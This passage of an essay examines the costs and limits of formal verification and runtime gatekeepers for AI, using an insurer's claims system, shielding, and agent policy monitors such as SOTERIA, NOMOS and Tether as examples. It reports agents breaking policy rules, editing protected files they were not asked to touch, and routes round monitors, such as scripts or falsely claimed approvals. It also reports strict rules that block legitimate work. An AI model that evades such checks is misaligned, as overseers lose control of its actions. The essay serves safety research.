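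Suppose the insurer's claims program has 5,000 lines and a person-day costs 500. Suppose also that the swap costs 50,000, the specification 175,000 and the approval 100,000. As before, the component gains the insurer 30,000 a month, and the next ordinary model would cost 150,000 to install.

| Cost of proof | Proof | Total cost of moving | Time to pay for itself at a retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
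| At the seL4 rate | 1,250,000 | 1,575,000 | 47.5 months |
| At the xv6 rate | 75,000 | 400,000 | 8.3 months |
| Free | 0 | 325,000 | 5.8 months |

The fall in proof costs has already brought most of the reduction in payback time that cheaper proofs can bring. Free proofs would shorten the payback by only another two and a half months, because the specification is now the largest cost. The table also applies only if the monthly gain is positive. If the insurer has to hire 175 people to read claims, the gain is negative and the component never pays for itself.

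### What does AI still leave to people?

Software rarely comes with a statement of what to prove like Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line and has a meaning mathematicians agree on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan for the xv6 proof and were heavily involved in writing its specifications. Their prompts to Claude totaled about three times the length of their paper.

Anthropic could move quickly partly because its specifications came from existing tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB on a modelled computer. They don't rule out other bugs, so an insurer's program could meet the same standard and still miscalculate every payout.

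A specification can also omit what the system is meant to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved which outputs xv6 may produce, but not that it will ever produce one. They checked that by running the system. If an insurer specified only that payouts must never exceed the policy limit, a program that refused every claim would meet the specification.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written programs come with a useful specification. They reproduced an existing method, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On the HumanEval programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% referred to a separately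 written specification, though Vempaty and colleagues point out that a program without such a reference can still contain a meaningful condition.

They then tested their own method, which ties every program to a specification. Of the programs it verified, 11.5% on one set of problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Most of these failures probably occurred because the specification missed part of what the problem required. On the second set, only 7.8% of all attempts succeeded from start to finish. Newer models may do better.

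AI makes similar errors when it translates real systems into logic. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a particular database program. Claude returned what was essentially the appendix of a well-known paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with the program. An insurer that asked for a formal version of its claims practice might get a textbook version instead. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the studies they cite support their point. In one, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

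This is why Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. A verified program also depends on the software that runs it, called the runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified compression program whose proofs did not cover Lean's runtime, where random testing found a memory error.

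AI could reduce the human work without removing it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two drafts give different answers. An experienced claims assessor, if the insurer still employs one, could then decide those cases without reading formal logic.

### Can anyone certify a general AI?

Some researchers think guarantees will never cover the most capable systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of an AI that can run any computation and keep rewriting its own code, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. On this view, only a system without that generality could be certified.

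*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a related limit on verifying individual decisions. It defines a case's complexity as the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Any fixed verifier that never approves a violation will be unable to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity.

These results don't prevent a buyer from getting a safety guarantee, because the buyer doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can accept only systems that come with a proof of safety and reject the rest, including some that are safe. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. However, the buyer may have to turn away the most capable systems.

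Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is the weakest, because even if such a system can predict the world well, its knowledge might exist only in weights that nobody can audit.

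Neither side's argument settles the insurer's case. A payout calculator is simple enough to prove correct, but nobody can yet specify what counts as a correct reading of a written account. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that vague ideas such as "harm" are hard to formalise for a chatbot. One of their options is a formal specification that uses a neural network to recognise such concepts, but the guarantee then depends on the network recognising them correctly.

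### What would a legal mandate change?

Without a legal mandate for a safety guarantee, the insurer compares the component with the next language model and may ignore harm to its customers. If the law required a guarantee, the insurer would have to choose between using the component, doing the work by hand and giving up the service. It could then choose the component even if the language model were more capable, because using the model would be illegal.

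Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe. If they had to show this with numbers, a government could limit, for example, how many accidents of a given size a system may cause each year.

With present methods, the insurer could probably meet a mandate that covered only payout calculations and deadlines. A mandate that covered the whole claims decision would, on the earlier assumptions, send 7,000 claims a day back to human assessors. If the insurer no longer had 175 trained assessors, customers would wait longer for their money, which is also a harm.

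The law would also have to define what the proof must show. Almost all the programs in Vempaty and colleagues' first experiment would meet a requirement for "verified software", even though most had no stated result to verify. A company that needs a certificate by a deadline has an incentive to choose the weakest specification the regulator will accept.

A regulator could avoid this by writing the specification itself, at least for rules that all insurers share. That would also spread the cost. If 20 insurers split the 175,000 in the example, each would pay 8,750, and the component would pay for itself in under three months instead of eight. A mistake in the shared specification would affect all 20, so the regulator would need a quick way to correct it and have the proofs redone.

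## Can a verified gatekeeper be placed around a model instead?

An insurer that can't specify how to read a customer's account of what happened could still use a language model to read it, and check what the model tries to do. Every payment would have to pass through a verified gatekeeper, a small program proved to enforce written rules. The insurer wouldn't have to prove anything about the model, so it could use one that is far too complicated to verify.

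### The design comes from control engineering

The Simplex architecture dates from the late 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It divides control of a machine among three parts. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time and performs well, but is unverified. A simpler safety controller performs less well but was certified in advance. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine and switches control to the safety controller when danger is near.

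The decision module must switch to the safety controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller could take over there and keep the machine within its limits from then on. Engineers have used Simplex for automated landing manoeuvres on the F-16 fighter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar system, Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

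*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) later showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof about the safety controller. In the paper's case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put the shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. The second kind works even with a finished system that has no information about the shield.

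### How a shield protects a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a controller that learns to run a hot water tank cheaply. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the controller has to experiment. The designers do know these facts:

- The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
- An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed valve lets in nothing.
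- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.
- After opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it alone for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

The method treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst possible flow of water.

1. It lists every situation that can arise. Each one combines a water level, a valve position and the time since the valve last moved. The full game has 602 states, including one for a broken rule and one for a tank that behaves in a way the designers had ruled out.
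2. It marks as lost every state that already breaks a rule.
3. It marks as lost every state in which all the available actions could lead to a lost state. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve opened two seconds ago. The valve must stay open for another second, which could bring the level to 100, so this state is lost. A tank with 96 litres and a valve that opened one second ago is therefore lost too.
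4. It repeats the third step until it finds no more lost states. The remaining states are the winning region $W$, from which the controller can stay safe forever.

Let $g$ be the current state, $l$ the latest observation of the tank and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the state that follows action $a$. The shield allows the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}.$$

The thresholds follow from the worst case over three seconds:

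| Level | Action the controller wants | Worst levels over the next three seconds | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Open the valve | 95, 97, 99 | Allows it |
| 94 | Open the valve | 96, 98, 100 | Blocks it |
| 4 | Close the valve | 3, 2, 1 | Allows it |
| 3 | Close the valve | 2, 1, 0 | Blocks it |

At 1 litre the controller can open the valve again, and the level won't fall further because at least as much water flows in as out. At 94 litres the shield blocks the action even though the tank might not overflow, because water could flow out in the meantime but isn't guaranteed to.

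Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such shields are correct, meaning that the controller never breaks a rule and always has at least one action left. They also prove that the shields interfere minimally, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the designers' model could then force a violation.

Both results assume that the designers' model allows for everything the real environment can do, and that the shield observes the environment correctly and starts in the winning region. They don't depend on how the learner picks its actions, so the same shield would work for a different learner.

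Computing the tank's shield took less than a second, and the controller learned the best policy faster with the shield than without it. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is the need for an approximate model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates this model automatically, but for small grid-world games whose rules already exist as code, whereas an insurer has no code that describes its customers.

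### A payment rule for an agent

Rules about an agent's tool calls need a simpler model, because the gatekeeper can see each call and its result. Suppose an insurer lets its agent pay claims of up to 1,000 and requires a person's approval for anything larger. In logic, every payment $c$ must satisfy

$$c.\text{amount} > 1000 \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, a:\ a \prec c,\ \ a.\text{claim} = c.\text{claim},\ \ a.\text{amount} = c.\text{amount},$$

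where $a$ is a person's approval and $a \prec c$ means that it came before the payment.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) enforces rules of this form on customer service agents. One rule lets an airline agent cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. Separate contracts cover single calls, for example by requiring a payment to be positive.

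SOTERIA checks the agent twice. Before acting, the agent writes its plan as a flowchart, and the Dafny verifier tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. A plan to look up a claim and pay 1,500 without asking anyone would fail, and the agent would have to revise it. While the agent works, a monitor adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks the call if the combined record would break a rule. If a person approved 1,500 and the agent tries to pay 1,800, the monitor stops the payment because the amounts don't match.

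A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, can do similar checks. It can look for a counterexample, such as a payment of 1,001 with no approval. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the plan obeys the rule. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds tests for agents, includes a rule that an agent must check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker. It translates this rule into conditions for a solver called Z3, which then looks for conflicting sequences of calls up to a fixed length.

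The insurer's rule would let the agent pay 1,500 twice on one approval. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids this by letting each confirmation cover only one attempt. Its gatekeeper also takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a payment through by claiming that someone approved it.

Some policy languages let a designer prove properties of the whole set of rules. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 rules for coding agents in the proof checker Lean. They proved seven properties that hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long. One is that data labelled secret never reaches the agent.

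### Fewer violations, but sometimes less work done

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models, and none of the models broke a rule. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting a task as completed even if the agent broke a rule along the way:

| Tasks | Violations without SOTERIA | With it | Tasks completed without SOTERIA | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 11 | 0 | 64% | 88% |
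| Retail service | 17 | 0 | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 34 | 0 | 30.2% | 18.6% |

On the customer service tasks, the plan helped the agent finish more work. On the file and document tasks, the agent completed 13 of 43 without SOTERIA but broke a rule in eight of them. With SOTERIA, it completed eight and broke no rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful the violations would have been.

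The zero violation counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced, and they corrected some wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Verifying plans alone did little to prevent violations. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations with verified plans, and none once the researchers added the monitor.

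The monitor's checks added negligible delay, but planning was expensive. An airline task cost about \$0.80 with SOTERIA and \$0.32 without it, because the agent made a new plan each time the customer replied. File tasks needed only one plan, and their cost fell from \$0.97 to \$0.43 with SOTERIA.

Yu and colleagues gave NOMOS a harder test by scoring it against a separate encoding of the airline's and retailer's policies. With NOMOS, the share of the airline agent's attempted changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. On retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline's starting figure is 36.8% if the policy is read as allowing a single confirmation to cover several changes.

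NOMOS checks each change in microseconds. When Yu and colleagues used a language model for these checks instead, the simulations took 74% longer. They also describe systems that rely more on formal methods. One of these, VeriGuard, proves that its policy code meets formal contracts. Another, FORGE, raised the pass rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%.

A strict rule can stop legitimate work. In a banking test, NOMOS allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also refused to pay a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The share of ordinary banking tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with 16 tasks this could be chance. In a test with the Slack messaging service, one repaired rule stopped the remaining successful attacks but cut the share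 of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Tether stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. In about two thirds of the stopped runs, the agent had tried to edit a protected file that the task didn't mention, so some institutions might welcome the interruption.

### The rules themselves can be wrong

Language models can translate a written policy into formal rules, but Yu and colleagues found that many of the resulting rules would not work. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 37% had structural defects, as did 13% of the 53 for the retailer. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the customer was authenticated, so the agent could never authenticate anyone.

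NOMOS found these defects without a prover, by comparing each rule with the list of available tools. Other mistakes appear only when someone tests the rule on past work. A telephone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in those that had gone well.

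Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield always leaves the learner an action to take. NOMOS has no such guarantee, because two of its rules can each pass the checks and still block each other.

People therefore have to review the rules. He et al. spent a few hours on each of their three sets, which contained 24 to 41 formulas. Rules for a real institution could take far longer. Sistla et al. note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop.

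### What can a gatekeeper miss?

A gatekeeper that enforces rules can miss harm that no rule describes. An agent could refuse a valid claim politely, on time and within every limit. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, the agent sometimes sent an attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22% of the runs on one of their benchmarks and 28% on the other can't be judged without reading the content. For example, an agent might make a harmful change to code in a file it is allowed to edit. They conclude that no formal monitor can handle these cases.

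**A shield can fail if it relies on a wrong reading of the world.** Suppose the water tank's gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 96. The shield lets the controller open the valve, and three seconds later the level could reach 102. The insurer has the same problem if its model misreads an account. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design to perception, so that a safety system works with the learned software that interprets a vehicle's surroundings. To apply this design, the insurer would need a simpler, verified way to read customers' letters, and it is hard to see what that would be.

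**Steps that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together.** An agent that may pay up to 1,000 without approval could pay 900 twice on the same claim. The insurer can prevent this by limiting the total paid per claim, but the gatekeeper must then keep a record of earlier payments. Tether similarly tracks confidential information. If an agent copies a confidential file into a public report, Tether treats the report as confidential too and blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy.

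A gatekeeper's payment rule is useless if the agent can get around it by running a script or logging in to the bank's website. Tether tries to prevent this by running each command in an isolated copy of the system and observing its effects before making them permanent. It stopped all 344 harmful runs whose effects it could fully model, but it doesn't yet model databases or programs that continue in the background, so it can only block those or refer them to the user. Like any verified program, the gatekeeper also depends on the software it runs on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes the decision module or safety controller.

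An office may also have no safe fallback when a gatekeeper blocks an action. An aircraft can pull up, but blocking an insurance payment leaves a customer without money. If a gatekeeper wrongly stopped 4.7% of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims, people would have to handle those 470 claims themselves, a day's work for about 12 assessors.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI?

The largest public effort to build gatekeepers for AI was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, David Dalrymple, was the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. An early call for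 proposals, still listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects, invited companies to build products with "our gatekeeper AI".

The programme has since cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose and put the money into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway.

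Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA says its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved false.

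The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists the Simplex design, which has a main controller, a monitor and a certified backup, as a possible later application. For now, an insurer can expect cheaper proof tools from the programme, but not a finished gatekeeper.

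### Do gatekeepers make a model easier or harder to replace?

A gatekeeper could make a model easier to replace, because the rules belong to the institution and don't depend on the model. A limit on payments, for example, holds from a new model's first day, before anyone has learned how the model behaves. He and colleagues enforced the same rules on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Yu and colleagues moved their airline rules from a Gemma model to Llama 3.3 70B, where violations fell from 86.9% of attempted changes to 7.1%.

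Such rules also form part of the specification that a guaranteed-safe component would need anyway. The gatekeeper logs what it blocks, so the institution can compare how often two models' actions are blocked under the same rule.

This independence has limits. With SOTERIA in place, success on the airline tasks still ranged from 60% to 88% depending on the model, so a buyer must still test whether a new model performs well enough. The buyer must also test for harm that the rules don't cover. The rules name particular tools and their inputs, so changing tools can require new rules even when the model stays the same.

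A gatekeeper could entrench an unverified model by making it acceptable to use. Making such models acceptable is partly the purpose of a gatekeeper. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* presents the ability to run uncertified controllers as a benefit, and ARIA hopes its tools will allow AI into work that now needs human oversight. An institution that would never have let a model make payments might do so with a gatekeeper, and then come to depend on the model.

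Both effects appear in the earlier example of a forced retirement, where the component cost 250,000 more than the next ordinary model, gained 30,000 a month (50,000 of harm prevented, minus 20,000 in extra costs) and so paid for itself in a little over eight months. Now suppose the insurer already has a gatekeeper whose rules save 100,000 of the component's specification cost, and which prevents an amount $h$ of the same harm each month. The payback time in months becomes

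$$\frac{250{,}000 - 100{,}000}{30{,}000 - h}.$$

If $h$ is 5,000, the component pays for itself in six months, so the gatekeeper has made replacement easier. If $h$ is 20,000, it takes 15 months, and at 30,000 the component never pays for itself. The two effects cancel when $h$ is 12,000, about a quarter of the harm the component would prevent.

Keeping the model may then be the right choice, since the gatekeeper has already prevented much of the harm. However, the insurer may overestimate $h$, because the gatekeeper's log records every payment it stopped but not the valid claims that the model refused without breaking the rules. To estimate the harm from those refusals, the insurer would need people to review a random sample of the decisions that the gatekeeper allowed.

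If an institution sends blocked cases to assessors, they keep some practice, but it would have only 12 of the 250 people it would need to work without the model. An institution that dismisses its assessors because it has a gatekeeper loses even this partial manual fallback.
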